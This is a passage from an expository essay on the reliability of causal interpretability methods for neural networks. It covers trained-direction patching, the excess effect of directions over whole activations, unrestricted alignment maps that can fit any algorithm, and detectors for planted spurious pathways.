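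They found much less sign of the problem in unmodified models, where at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. They also trained directions that had to avoid the main known signal, so any success might look suspicious. None of the 2,232 such successes in Pythia-6.9B showed the warning sign, but 49 of 154 did in Qwen2.5-7B on a test of subject–verb agreement. The low figures are only partly reassuring, because when the same check was run on planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 percent of cases with neurons out of range but at most 2.6 percent of cases where every neuron stayed in range.

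Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examine why patching a trained direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation that contains it. On one benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the changes are small enough to ignore curvature. So if the whole has an effect of 3 and one part has an effect of 5, the rest must have an effect of −2.

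The usual training objective always rewards a larger effect, so it favours directions that leave out the parts of the activation that oppose them. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training directions to match the whole activation's effect, and most of the excess over that effect disappeared. They recommend reporting the whole activation's effect beside that of any trained direction.

This comparison flags the suspect MLP direction, which has an effect of 46.7 percent against −8 percent for the whole activation. But it also finds an excess in the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, and it doesn't detect the suspect direction in the original toy example, where that direction and the whole activation have the same effect. As Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge, the size of an effect can't show whether a direction represents the intended variable.

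### Maps that can match anything

Interchange interventions are supposed to test this by comparing the network with an algorithm. But networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so the researcher first needs an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new numbers. The researcher swaps some of these numbers between inputs, and the map converts the result back. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be simple.

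Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any network can match any algorithm for a task under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No two inputs give the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
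- The network solves the task.

If each activation vector identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect look up the input, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and choose activations that make the network produce that output. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable, and prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in some networks.

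Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that don't solve the task. With flexible maps, randomly initialised language models matched an algorithm for the naming task on 100 percent of swaps. The maps also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with two small Pythia models that had finished training without learning the task. Combined with Joshi and colleagues' position, this means that an unrestricted map puts every algorithm in the same equivalence class, so even a perfect score can't rule any of them out.

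Restricting the maps restores some of the test's value. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the naming task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start of training, while the score of a linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, rose roughly as the model learned. It also helps to test on names that weren't used in training. When Sutter and colleagues did this, the flexible map's score fell sharply, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training names.

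Neither safeguard is complete. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, and Tanyel and Ayvaz's excess effects came from single linear directions. Sutter and colleagues advise linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

Assuming linearity may be reasonable for some architectures but not others. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but it describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences using clearly non-linear representations. A linear map could therefore find a variable in a transformer but miss the same variable in a recurrent network. A more flexible map might find it there, but might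 also find it in a network with random weights.

### What the researcher has to establish again

Causal theory doesn't guarantee that a result means the same in a new architecture, but it provides a standard for checking results there. Suppose someone claims that Mamba and GPT-2 small represent names in the same way. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's edit at layer 39 changed the name Mamba gave, and a similar edit might work in GPT-2. Both experiments would measure well-defined effects, but the claim would still need evidence that each edit uses computations that occur in natural runs, and that the same kind of map, tested on unseen names, succeeds in the trained networks but fails in random ones.

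Some of these checks need redesigning. Liu and Chen's detector limits the activity of MLP neurons at the last position, but Mamba has no separate MLP layers. A researcher could limit the gate or the recurrent state instead, but would first have to plant hidden pathways in Mamba and check whether the substitute detects them.
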